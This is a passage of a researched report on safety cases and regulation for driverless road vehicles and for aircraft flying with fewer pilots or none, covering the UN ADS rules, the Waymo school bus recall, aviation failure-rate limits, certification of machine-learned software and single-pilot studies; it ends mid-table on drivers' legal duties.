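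UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, addresses whether the safety case as a whole is complete and well supported. Koopman was its main author. It lists many topics that a case should address, including maintenance and the mistakes of people outside the vehicle, and it calls for independent assessment. It does not set a minimum level of driving skill or a limit on acceptable risk, so a company could follow it carefully and still choose a safety target that the public would reject.

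### What the UN adopted in June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) adopted Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that the two regulations apply the same technical requirements through different treaties. Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement, in which an authority approves a type of vehicle before sale and other member countries recognise the approval. The global regulation falls under a 1998 agreement, whose members write it into their own law and may let manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

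Regulation No. 185 applies to heavy trucks and buses as well as cars, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026). In March, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 that both texts relied more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Sidley, also describes the safety case as central to the approach.

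GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026) and UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* describe the main parts. The last column of the table comes from working papers for a meeting in Sydney in October 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises.

| Part | What the manufacturer must do | Open point in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management system | Run audited processes that control risk over the system's whole life | The European Commission wants a recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet |
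| Safety case | Show with evidence that the system can safely perform the whole driving task | Some requirements have no specific provision for assessing them |
| Tests | Combine simulation, test tracks and public roads, and show that the simulation is credible | The Commission wants more work on how to produce evidence for the safety case |
| Data recording | Fit a system that stores safety-related data | The UK notes that the rules omit recording when someone disables the system remotely |
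| In-service monitoring | Monitor performance continuously and report on it | The UK finds the definition of a "critical occurrence" logically inconsistent |
| Fallback | Make the vehicle bring itself to a *mitigated risk condition* when nobody can take over | The UK finds no provision for switching the system back on after a fault clears |

The missing provision on restarting matters for long-haul trucks. If a sensor alarm clears after a wash with 400 miles to go, the truck might be safe to drive on, or it might have a loose connector that will fail again in an hour. A developer's safety case would have to specify when a technician must inspect the truck before it continues.

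The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and technology companies in the US, commented on the draft in early 2026. It quoted requirements that the system drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", obey traffic rules and not cause collisions. The Alliance objected that the draft did not define the human baseline or explain how to measure against it. It also thought a flat ban on causing collisions was unachievable, given obscured sensors and the laws of physics, and preferred a ban on "unreasonable risk".

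The complaint about the baseline is fair. Under draft guidance described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers would explain how they define the competent and careful driver, and no approach would be preferred. A company could therefore compare its system with all sober drivers, a lower standard than rested and attentive drivers. Approval authorities will need to check how a company chose its benchmark before they consider its results.

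The draft required the vehicle to stay still after a collision until a "road safety agent" directed it to move. Cruise's car would not have dragged the woman if it had followed this rule. The Alliance pointed out that help may take a long time to arrive in much of the US. This delay is a serious problem if a truck is stopped in a motorway lane in West Texas, because waiting there exposes other drivers to a second crash.

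**Fallback and remote help.** The rules distinguish systems that may hand over to a person from those that never need one. SAE wanted the guidance to correct any suggestion that driverless systems could meet a lower standard when they stop. Its proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), would have both kinds of system aim for a safe location after leaving their operational design domain. A British paper for the Sydney meeting raised the possibility of new requirements for how a vehicle behaves when it does not get the remote support it expects. This failure occurred during San Francisco's power cut, and a safety case for a single car could easily miss it.

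### When the rules take effect

Regulation No. 185 can enter into force on about 30 January 2027 at the earliest. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July 2026. Under the 1958 agreement, the draft counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, and it enters into force on the day of its adoption. UN News reported that the rules would enter into force in "roughly one month", which is wrong for this regulation. The notification went out about a month after the vote, which may explain the mistake.

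The global regulation has no such date because it has no effect in a country until that country acts on it. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each member of the 1998 agreement is expected to start bringing some or all of it into national law. A country that finds it cannot do so must explain why in writing.

China published its mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles, including trucks, on 30 July 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the standard applies to new types from 1 July 2027 and to all types from 1 July 2028. China's delegate had said in January that the national rules followed the UN draft but added more detailed provisions.

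The EU has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. The rules, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, combine a safety management system, an assessment of the manufacturer's test results and reports on vehicles in use. They originally covered only small series, which for cars means up to 1,500 of each type a year. An amendment, also on EUR-Lex, adds technical requirements for automated valet parking.

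### Approval before sale, and the American alternative

Under type approval, a manufacturer cannot sell a vehicle until an authority has examined it. For an automated driving system, the authority has to audit the company's processes, assess the safety case and carry out some tests itself, and it can refuse approval if it isn't convinced.

Trucks complicate this because one company often makes the driving system and another the truck. The UK has suggested approving the system separately, so that a developer would not have to repeat the whole assessment for every truck model. In the same paper, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the UK also warns that suppliers might withhold information and that legal responsibility could become unclear. These risks matter in the worked example because the truck maker may supply the backup steering and the developer the self-test, and neither company can support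 the subclaim about backups on its own.

In the US, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. NHTSA tests some vehicles afterwards and can require a recall if it finds a defect. The standards cover brakes, lights, airbags and other equipment, but not the ability to drive. A robotaxi company that fits its system to a car with ordinary controls therefore needs no federal approval of how well the system drives, though states may require permits.

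Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, needed a federal exemption because its car has no steering wheel or pedals, and several federal standards assume that a driver will use such controls. NHTSA granted the exemption, with conditions, on 30 July 2026. By law, such an exemption can cover no more than 2,500 vehicles in any 12 months and lasts up to two years, though the company can apply to renew it. The applicant has to persuade NHTSA that leaving out the equipment does not make the vehicle unreasonably less safe.

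Conditions on an exemption can give NHTSA information that it would otherwise have to request or obtain through an investigation. When it exempted Nuro's delivery robot in 2020, for instance, it required the company to report on how the robot and its driving system performed and to inform the communities where the robot would operate.

Zoox faces a cap and special conditions because its car has no steering wheel, while Waymo can plan for 20,000 cars without this federal limit because its cars have steering wheels, even though nobody uses them. This is rather odd, since the driving software poses much the same risk in both. A regulator starting afresh would surely attach the conditions to the software.

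The US could use the UN's global regulation to do that, but it would not fit easily into American law. Federal safety standards must be objective, so that a manufacturer can tell whether its vehicle complies. The Alliance argues that auditing a company's processes or judging its safety case does not meet this test. It still supported adopting the UN text and suggested putting the procedural parts into ordinary regulations. AAMVA (2026), the association of US motor vehicle administrators, supported the draft's focus on performance.

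For now, NHTSA is working on voluntary guidance. On 31 July 2026 it invited comments on possible chapters about safety cases, remote assistance, maintenance and other topics, with a deadline a year later.

### Who checks the case

A company that writes its own safety case has an interest in finding its vehicles safe. It chooses the claims, runs most of the tests and usually keeps the evidence private. Aurora has published the structure of its safety case and said that it completed the case for driverless runs between Dallas and Houston before launching them in 2025. Outsiders can see what kinds of claim Aurora makes but cannot check the evidence, and under self-certification no federal official has to check it either.

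A safety case can miss a serious danger even when others review it. In September 2006, a fire on a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan destroyed the aircraft and killed all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had recently completed a safety case for the Nimrod. An official review by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave found in 2009 that a competent safety case would have revealed the danger. The people who prepared the case had assumed that the Nimrod must be safe after some 30 years of service. The Ministry of Defence and an independent adviser, QinetiQ, were supposed to scrutinise their work, but neither did so properly.

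A driverless-vehicle company with half a million uneventful miles may be tempted to make the same assumption. The Alliance argues that such reviews of a company's processes are subjective because the result depends on who does the judging, and that bringing in a third party doesn't solve the problem.

The alternative, a fixed driving test, could not cover every situation on open roads. If a situation has ten features, such as the weather, the light and the position of a pedestrian, and each can take five values, there are nearly 10 million combinations. Testing 50 a day on a track would take more than 500 years. An authority could select a few hundred, but if it published them, developers would tune their systems to pass, and a good score would be weak evidence of how those systems handle the other combinations.

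The safety case seems unavoidable, and the objection is about who reads it. Approval authorities could choose some tests without telling the company. They could also ask for the raw data behind a few randomly chosen claims, and pay specialists to look for defeaters, which are reasons a claim might not hold. The UN's draft guidance, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), covers confirmatory testing by authorities, which is a start. Much will depend on whether the authorities can hire people who understand the systems as well as the developers do.

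Japan has asked the UN group to consider *end-to-end* systems, in which one AI model does everything from interpreting the camera images to choosing the steering angle. These systems will be harder to examine than others because it is difficult to see why the model made a decision or to reproduce a failure. Arguing from the design of the parts, as in the steering example, is also difficult, so the developer has to depend more on tests and monitoring.

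### The school bus recall as a test of monitoring

Regulators accept gaps in the evidence before launch partly because they expect monitoring to reveal problems afterwards. Waymo's school bus recall is a good test of that expectation.

NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025, after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving round a stopped school bus. In November, the Austin school district reported that Waymo's cars had illegally passed its buses 19 times since the school year began in August. The district asked Waymo to stop operating while buses were loading and unloading, and Waymo refused. Waymo finished installing a software fix in about 3,000 cars in November and filed a recall in December, when it considered the repair complete.

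People outside the company brought these cases to public attention, helped by cameras on Austin's buses. The cases would not have appeared in crash reports, because the cars hit nobody. NHTSA's standing reporting requirement for automated vehicles covers crashes. In its 2026 request to renew that requirement, the agency proposed to reduce the burden on companies and focus on the information most critical to safety.

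A few school weeks should have been enough to show whether the fix worked. Nineteen violations in about 13 weeks is roughly 1.5 a week. If the fix had done nothing, the chance of two school weeks without a violation would have been about 5%, so two or three clean weeks would have been fairly good evidence of an improvement. Instead, the violations continued, and Austin's total had reached at least two dozen by late January. Within about two months, there was a defeater for the claim that the fix had solved the problem.

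Better recognition of buses would not by itself prevent a mistake like the remote agent's wrong answer on 12 January, so a safety case for the fix would also have needed a separate claim about the remote agents.

Most of the incidents in NHTSA's *recall query*, the investigation it opened in November 2026, came after the fix, but the fix may still have reduced violations. If the count began with the 2025 school year, it covered about three months of school before the fix and nine after it. If the vehicles encountered the same number of buses each month, a fix that halved the rate of violations would still leave 60% of them after it. Growth in the fleet would raise that share further.

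A partial fix is still not enough, since a recall is meant to remove the defect. But the example shows why regulators need the number of encounters as well as the number of violations. Waymo reports no citations since March 2026, which is encouraging, but citations depend on somebody recording the violation, and schools were closed for part of that time.

The UN rules might not have caught the problem sooner. According to the Alliance's comments, the draft's reporting thresholds are based on medical attention and towed vehicles, and a car that passes a bus without touching anyone meets neither. The European Commission has proposed adding *leading indicators*, which are measures of warning signs such as near misses. It tested some on recordings of human driving that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, the distance to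 the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832.

Neither measure would flag a car passing a school bus on an empty road. Manufacturers would also have to count breaches of important traffic rules, but a car that does not recognise a stop signal cannot detect its own breach. Recordings from bus cameras, or human reviews of a random sample of encounters, would provide a check that does not depend on the car recognising the signal.

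The Commission also wants to specify how a monitoring finding should lead to corrective action and a review of the vehicle's approval. GlobalAutoRegs lists January 2028 as the target for intermediate drafts of the next amendments and January 2029 as the deadline for final ones. Even with the amendments, an approval authority will have to decide how many incidents, such as driving past a stopped school bus, justify taking a fleet off the road.

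## Certifying aircraft that fly with fewer pilots or none

Unlike a robotaxi in the US, an aircraft needs official approval of its design, including the systems that fly it, before an airline can use it. For large aircraft, approval depends partly on numerical limits on how often each kind of failure may happen. Many of those limits are based on the assumption that pilots will deal with the failure, so an aircraft with fewer pilots may have to meet stricter ones.

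### Limits down to one in a billion

Engineers list what each system could do wrong, such as lose all hydraulic pressure or display a false airspeed. They class each failure by its worst effect, then design the system so that the failure happens no more often than the class allows. FAA and EASA guidance for large aircraft uses these figures:

| Class | Worst effect | Highest average rate per flight hour |
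|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000, as a guide |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, a smaller safety margin, perhaps injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few people seriously hurt or killed | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

The strictest limit comes from a rough calculation. When the authorities set the limit, large aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of them. To keep new designs from doing worse, the authorities allowed all systems together to cause one such accident per ten million hours. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, so each could occur at most once per billion hours. An aircraft with 500 possible catastrophic failures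 could meet every limit and still have five times as many such accidents as intended.

Nobody can confirm a rate of one failure per billion flight hours by flying. By the rule of three, that would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or 750 years for 1,000 aircraft each flying 4,000 hours a year. Engineers therefore calculate the rate from the failure rates of parts.

If a flight computer fails once in 10,000 hours and technicians test it before each ten-hour flight, the chance that it fails during a flight is one in 1,000. With two independent computers, the chance of losing both is one in a million per flight, or 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is 100 times the limit of 10⁻⁹. With three, the chance of losing all of them is one in a billion per flight, or 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which meets the limit.

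That leaves room for only 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ common-cause failures per hour, so at most about one computer failure in 110,000 may have a cause that disables all three. The Boeing 787's generator control units, which all ran the same software, show how hard that is to guarantee. The authorities also forbid any design in which a single failure could be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is.

Small aeroplanes have looser limits than large ones. For the lightest single-engined types, US guidance has allowed up to one catastrophic failure per million flight hours, because fewer people would die in a crash.

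### How the calculation relies on pilots

How severely engineers classify a failure depends on what the crew can do about it. If pilots can easily handle a fault, engineers may rate it as major and allow it to happen once in 100,000 flight hours. If nobody is there to handle it and the aircraft would crash, the same fault is catastrophic, and the designer has to make it 10,000 times rarer or have a machine do what the pilots did.

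Boeing's safety assessment of the 737 MAX relied on a wrong assumption about pilots. The aircraft had software called MCAS that could push its nose down. Boeing rated an unintended activation in normal flight as a "major" hazard because it expected pilots to recognise and counter it. The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had left out the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off at the same time. Crews on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, faced those alarms and lost control, and 346 people died.

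Pilots also make mistakes that a machine would not. A designer gets no credit under the failure limits for removing those mistakes, but might get some from an authority that compared overall accident rates.

Aviation medicine counts on the second pilot too. Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs* (single-pilot operations), mention the "1% rule" that authorities use to set medical limits. It lets an airline pilot fly with up to a 1% chance per year of becoming incapacitated. A year has 8,760 hours, so this is about one in a million per hour. Roughly a tenth of a flight is close enough to the ground for a sudden collapse to be critical, and the rule's usual derivation assumes that the other pilot fails to take over once in 100 times. The risk of a crash is then

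10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour.

With one pilot, the factor of 1/100 no longer applies. Neither does the factor of 1/10, because a collapse in cruise also ends in a crash if nobody can land the aircraft. Unless automation takes over, the risk returns to one in a million per hour. To bring it back to one in a billion, the automation has to save 999 of every 1,000 flights on which the pilot collapses. An emergency autoland system that failed once in 100 attempts would leave the risk ten times too high.

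US accident data from 1980 to 1989, which Rutten and colleagues take from an FAA circular, fit this reasoning. Charter and similar flights had 32 cases of incapacitation and 32 deaths, all on flights with one pilot. Scheduled airlines had 51 cases, and the other pilot landed safely every time. The charter figure probably exaggerates the danger, because a solo pilot who recovered and landed would seldom appear in accident records. A second pilot who fails as often as once in 17 times could also produce 51 safe landings out of 51, so the airline data support the 1/100 figure but don't prove it.

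### Why learned software is hard to certify

The authorities require more careful software development the more dangerous a mistake would be. They do not ask for the software's failure rate because a program either contains a mistake or does not, unlike parts, which wear out at rates engineers can measure.

Under DO-178C, the usual standard for airborne software, developers write down each requirement and trace it through the design to the code. They also trace the code back to check that every line serves a requirement. For software that could cause a catastrophe, tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself.

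This works poorly for a neural network. Suppose a developer trains one to find other aircraft in camera images. The code that runs it is mostly multiplication and addition, which is easy to trace. But the network's behaviour depends on perhaps ten million numbers set during training, and nobody can say which requirement any one of them serves. The tests also become too easy to pass, because a single image may run nearly every line of code.

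*Towards certifiable AI in aviation* (2024) finds that existing guidelines for aircraft systems, software and data do not fully cover AI. Once trained, a neural network normally gives the same output for the same image, but its output for a slightly different image is hard to predict. EUROCAE, the European body that writes standards for aviation equipment, describes AI software as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", which is misleading for a trained network.

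Developers can partly replace the missing trace with evidence about data. They can specify the distances, backgrounds and lighting in which the network must find an aircraft, collect images of each, and keep some back for testing. To show with 95% confidence that the network misses fewer than one aircraft in 1,000, they need about 3,000 separate encounters without a miss. A thousand frames of one passing aircraft count as little more than one encounter. Showing the same miss rate for each of 20 conditions takes about 60,000 encounters.

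### Rules and standards for AI in aircraft

SAE International and EUROCAE have worked together since 2019 on a standard for software built with machine learning. They began with a gap analysis, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, which looks at why engineers cannot rely on existing standards. *Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval* (2022) then presented the development process meant to form the core of the new standard.

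The standard, called ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe, will at first cover only "frozen" models trained by supervised learning, according to The Air Current. Such a model learns from examples that people have labelled, then does not change in use. This restriction makes sense because a model that kept learning could differ from the one the authority approved.

In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. A EUROCAE listing shows it as a draft and gives a date of 31 December 2026. After publication, the authorities will still need to recognise the standard before developers can rely on it for approval.

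EASA has gone further than the FAA towards binding rules. It sorts AI into three levels. Level 1 assists people, Level 2 cooperates with them, and Level 3 is what EASA calls advanced automation. Its 2024 concept paper gave guidance for the first two levels, and a new version in June 2026 added Level 3 and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error.

EASA published its first proposed AI regulations in November 2025. They cover systems that assist or work with people, so they would not cover an aircraft that flies itself. The comment period closed in March, and EASA had not yet responded to the comments in September 2026, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal is meant to apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation.

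The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which changes in use. It proposes starting with lower-risk uses and building on experience. The roadmap is a work plan and does not approve any systems. AVweb's *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the FAA and EASA agreed to align their approval procedures for new technology and speed up the introduction of automated cockpit equipment.

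An authority can also approve a particular product under special conditions before general rules exist. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that EASA's AI programme manager had said that, in early 2026, the agency might certify an AI system that detects other aircraft. This forecast is not evidence that EASA approved the system.

### A simple monitor that can overrule a learned function

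Developers can avoid some of these difficulties by not relying on the learned software for safety. In *runtime assurance*, a small conventional program monitors the learned function's behavior and can switch control to a simple backup. Engineers can develop the monitor, the switch and the backup under DO-178C because none of them uses machine learning. ASTM International, another standards body, has published F3269, a standard practice for this arrangement.

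Suppose a learned function chooses an aircraft's path, and the aircraft must stay at least 500 feet above the ground. The function can command a descent of up to 3,000 feet a minute, or 50 feet a second. The monitor takes one second to detect the problem and switch control to the backup, and the aircraft loses 50 feet in that time. It loses another 75 feet in the three seconds the backup takes to level it off. The monitor therefore has to intervene at 625 feet, or higher if the ground is rising.

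If the learned function issues a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor and backup fail to correct one in a million of those commands, an uncorrected dangerous command occurs once in a billion hours. The learned function can therefore be fairly unreliable as long as the monitor and backup are highly reliable.

US Air Force F-16 fighters have had a similar system since 2014, with a human pilot in place of the learned function. When the system predicts that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls it up. It has saved at least ten pilots who had blacked out or lost track of their height.

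The method works well for limits on height, speed or bank angle, because ordinary instruments measure them. It works much less well for perception. If a network fails to detect an approaching glider, a monitor that checks only height and speed will not catch the error. The monitor would need a separate sensor, such as radar, that does not share the camera's weaknesses. The backup must also be able to finish the flight.

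### One pilot awake and one asleep

Aircraft makers have proposed keeping two pilots on board but letting one fly alone during cruise while the other sleeps. EASA calls this *extended minimum-crew operations*, or eMCO. A later stage would put only one pilot on board. EU rules currently require two pilots for commercial flights in jets and in aircraft with more than nine passenger seats.

EASA commissioned a study of both ideas, led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, compare how one pilot and a crew of two would handle 25 situations in cruise, from a routine radio call to a fire. They also draw on two simulator experiments, a survey of pilots and interviews with manufacturers.

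*Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of Sleep Inertia”* (Rutten, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) describes an Airbus A320 simulator experiment on *sleep inertia*, the grogginess and poor thinking that follow waking. Ten pilots in five crews arrived at 3 a.m. and began their simulated flights at 6 a.m. Half an hour later, each crew's first officer went to sleep in the cockpit.

In one version of the flight, the destination airport closed unexpectedly after 67 minutes, so the captain had to wake the first officer. An engine caught fire three minutes later. In the other version, the first officer's rest ended on schedule after two and a half hours, and the engine caught fire 40 minutes later, when any grogginess should have worn off.

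The newly woken crews dealt with the fire as quickly as the others. But the experiment compared only three woken crews with two in the other version, so it could have missed a large difference. One of the three woken first officers did not think he was fit to act, and his captain had to manage alone.

The captains' tiredness may be the more important result. Four of the five crews reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. The 3 a.m. start probably made the fatigue worse, though many long-haul flights also run overnight.

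The second experiment, in an Airbus A350 simulator, tested how pilots flying alone handled failures and a passenger's medical emergency. Those who woke their colleague early had less work than those who waited. One pilot chose an unsuitable airport for a diversion, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the second pilot returned. Most participants found it hard to follow a rule that the woken pilot must wait before helping.

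### What the second pilot provides

**Detecting incapacitation.** In an older simulation, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. Rutten and colleagues found no instrument that does as well. A cabin attendant could look in every 15 minutes, but the average delay would be 7.5 minutes, five times as long. The attendant might also miss a pilot who was confused but awake, and cargo flights often have no attendants.

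Drowsiness is a much more common danger than sudden collapse. In the study's survey, pilots reported subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours, some 2,000 times the one-in-a-million rate behind the 1% rule. The figure is very rough because the survey did not define the term and the answers probably include ordinary tiredness. It also shows that today's two-pilot crews are often less alert than the comparison assumes.

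**Taking over quickly.** Published research has found that sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking, can last up to 35 minutes, so a sleeping pilot would be slow to take over. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, people can typically act effectively for only 15 to 30 seconds without oxygen. A sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand what had happened and put on a mask within that time.

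Pilots cross-check each other's settings and decisions. A pilot who checks his own decision may repeat the mistake that led to it. Software can check some predictable tasks, but the study found no technology or procedure that replaces a second pilot's judgement on questions such as where to divert.

One pilot would fly alone for two to two and a half hours while the other rests, and healthy pilots go a little more than two hours between toilet visits on average. If the pilot flying has to leave the cockpit, the only other pilot on board would have to take over and may have just woken up.

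Rutten and colleagues conclude that manufacturers cannot currently show that one pilot in cruise would be as safe as two. This does not establish that one pilot would be less safe. Manufacturers had not disclosed how their planned systems would work, so the researchers could not judge whether they would solve the problems of flying with one pilot. But the burden of proof belongs with the companies that want to change a system with a very good record.

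EASA accepted the conclusion and said it had expected it. The agency will now focus on a "smart cockpit" with equipment that reduces workload and detects tired or incapacitated pilots. It will first gather experience with this cockpit on two-pilot flights. AIN's *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* (2025) reported the outcome in June. EASA had already moved its target for reduced crews from 2027 to 2030, according to Mexico Business News' *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (2025).

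### The manufacturers' case and the pilots' case

Manufacturers point out that modern airliners already fly themselves through most of the cruise, and that one pilot is alone at the controls when the other naps or uses the toilet. In Europe these naps may last up to 45 minutes. A longer, planned rest could leave both pilots fresher for the landing. Airbus listed its design aims in a 2022 presentation summarised by Rutten and colleagues, including better management of drowsiness, simpler controls, more help with failures and a safe way to take a toilet break.

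They can also point to small business jets approved for one pilot, such as the Cessna Citation 525 and the Pilatus PC-24. This precedent is weak because authorities accept a higher accident risk for aircraft with few seats.

Single-pilot cruise is meant to reduce the number of pilots on long flights, but the savings depend on flight duty limits. According to the study, these limits are unlikely to change, so there is no clear economic benefit. If airlines need a legal change before they can save money, the safety case has to justify both having only one pilot at the controls during cruise and longer duty for the smaller crew.

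Pilots' organisations say the idea is commercially driven. Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now* quotes IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, as saying its concerns are "now supported by science". FLYER reports that the European Cockpit Association, which represents European pilots, also considers the idea stalled for now.

Manufacturers want to sell aircraft and unions want to protect jobs, so both have an interest in the result. The unions are right that today's cockpits do not support single-pilot cruise. But they overstate the science a little, because the study did not determine whether better equipment could support it, and its sleep experiment had only five crews.

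### Why a single-pilot airliner has to be able to fly itself

The second part of the study looked at an airliner with only one pilot from take-off to landing. If that pilot collapses, the aircraft has to choose an airport, fly there and land, and may also have to complete or abandon a take-off. Rutten and colleagues write that the aircraft "must be capable of autonomous flight". The pilot would mainly watch the automation and make decisions in unexpected situations.

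Most of the difficult automation needed for a pilotless airliner has to be ready before an airliner can fly with one pilot, so a manufacturer cannot treat the single-pilot airliner as an easy intermediate step. The pilot would still be useful when something happened that the designers had not planned for, but might have to make a difficult decision with little warning after hours of monotony.

A pilot on the ground could replace the second pilot in the cockpit, but this would require a data link that might fail or be attacked. The airline would save nothing if each ground pilot watched one flight continuously. Having each pilot watch several flights would bring back the staffing problem of remote assistance, and an aircraft cannot wait for an answer.

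### Freight aircraft with the pilot on the ground

Most companies that want to move the pilot to the ground have started with the Cessna Caravan, which is already approved as an ordinary aircraft. Reliable Robotics flew a Caravan with no one on board in 2023. The company says it has made progress with the FAA, but it still needs most of the approvals.

| Step | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Certification plans and methods of showing compliance | Accepted by the FAA, according to the company |
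| Detecting and avoiding other aircraft | The company completed tests for the FAA in April; the FAA was still finalising its standards |
| Automation from engine start to landing, with a pilot on board | The company hopes for approval in 18 to 24 months |
| The same aircraft with its pilot on the ground | At least three years away, by the chief executive's estimate |

The first two rows come from Reliable Robotics' funding announcement and its report on its tests, both from April 2026. The time estimates come from UA.News' *Reliable Robotics raises $115 million and surpasses $1 billion valuation*, which relays an interview by the news site TechCrunch. By those estimates, approval for a pilot on the ground would come in 2029 at the earliest.

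The company's announcement that it would "begin autonomous cargo operations in 2026" refers partly to a federal trial programme, with flights planned from Albuquerque to Santa Fe and to Durango, Colorado, to collect data for later approval. AVweb's *Remotely Piloted Caravan Flies at Albuquerque Sunport* notes that, after a demonstration at Albuquerque's airport, the FAA did not say whether a safety pilot was on board. The flight is therefore not evidence of pilotless service.

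A remote pilot would remain responsible for the flight and answer air traffic control. Reliable Robotics' data link uses two satellite networks, plus ground radio near busy airports, according to *Reliable Robotics Pursues FAA Certification for Network-Agnostic UAS Datalink System* (Oxford, 2026). Losing both networks at once should be rare, but the aircraft still needs a lost-link plan.

Joby Aviation, better known for electric air taxis, flew its automated Caravan 3,199 miles from California to North Carolina in September 2026. The aircraft's experimental certificate required a safety pilot on board, according to New Atlas' *Historic first US coast-to-coast autonomous flight completed* (2026). The safety pilot never touched the controls. Case's *‘First’ trans-USA autonomous flight* adds that a pilot on the ground was in charge and that the aircraft covered the distance in several stages.

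The flight shows that the system can handle unfamiliar airports and steer round storms, but it provides little evidence about reliability or flying without rest. Joby reports more than 800 automated flight hours. Even if none had involved a dangerous failure, the rule of three would exclude only failure rates above about one in 270 hours.

Merlin, a Boston company, has sought approval first from New Zealand's civil aviation authority, and the FAA is then to validate that approval. Merlin also plans to begin with pilots on board.

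The usual definition of a catastrophic failure depends on deaths, and an empty freighter that crashes in the desert may kill nobody. An authority could therefore accept a higher failure rate over empty land than over a city, but a rate that seems acceptable for a trial may not be acceptable once many aircraft fly around the clock. Suppose a pilotless aircraft crashes once in a million hours and 5% of those crashes kill someone on the ground. A hundred aircraft that each fly 1,500 hours a year would cause one fatal crash in about 133 years. Ten thousand aircraft that each fly 5,000 hours a year would cause two or three every year.

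### US rules for drones beyond the operator's sight

The FAA published a proposal for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight on 7 August 2025. The proposal, known as Part 108, would cover drones of up to 1,320 pounds flying below 400 feet. Manufacturers would declare that their drones meet accepted industry standards, a much simpler process than the approval a Cessna Caravan needs. This makes sense for a light drone with nobody on board, but one near the weight limit could seriously harm people below.

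The most disputed part of the FAA's proposed Part 108 drone rule is who has to give way. Crowell & Moring's *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule* (2026) explains that drones would have priority over crewed aircraft, with four exceptions. A drone would have to give way to an aircraft that broadcasts its position electronically or is taking off or landing at an airport or heliport. It would also have no priority in the controlled airspace around busier airports or over the most densely populated areas. More than half of the first round of comments addressed right of way, according to AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule*.

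The critics have a good point, because pilots can give way only to a drone they can see. FAA guidance allows 12.5 seconds for a pilot to spot another aircraft, recognise the danger and move out of the way. At 100 knots, an aircraft covers about 640 metres in that time. At that distance, a drone 1.5 metres wide looks as small as a one-centimetre object 4.3 metres away. Giving the drone priority may settle who is at fault in a collision but would do little to prevent one. Cheap transmitters for crewed aircraft would help more, because the drone could then detect those aircraft and move first.

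The final rule has missed the 1 February 2026 deadline set by a presidential order, and another deadline is close. FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* reports that a Department of Transportation official told an industry event the department had not wanted to lock itself into particular technologies. It also attributes the delay to a government shutdown and the reopening of comments in January.

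The White House has been reviewing the FAA's Part 108 rule since 10 July, and the legal deadline is 7 December 2026, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. As of 3 December, the FAA had not published the rule, so operators such as Zipline still needed individual permissions to fly beyond visual line of sight in the US.

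## Who takes over the driver's legal duties

If freight aircraft fly with a pilot on the ground, that pilot will remain legally responsible for the flight, so they will take on most of a captain's duties. A driverless truck has no equivalent person. Its automated driving system (ADS) takes over the driving, but the law also gives truck drivers several other duties that a computer cannot perform.

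### Duties other than driving

In the US, federal rules impose the first three duties in this table, and state traffic law imposes most of the others.

| Duty | What the driver has to do | Who could do it when the cab is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect the vehicle | Make sure before leaving that the brakes, tyres, lights and other parts work | A technician at the depot, with sensors keeping watch on the road |
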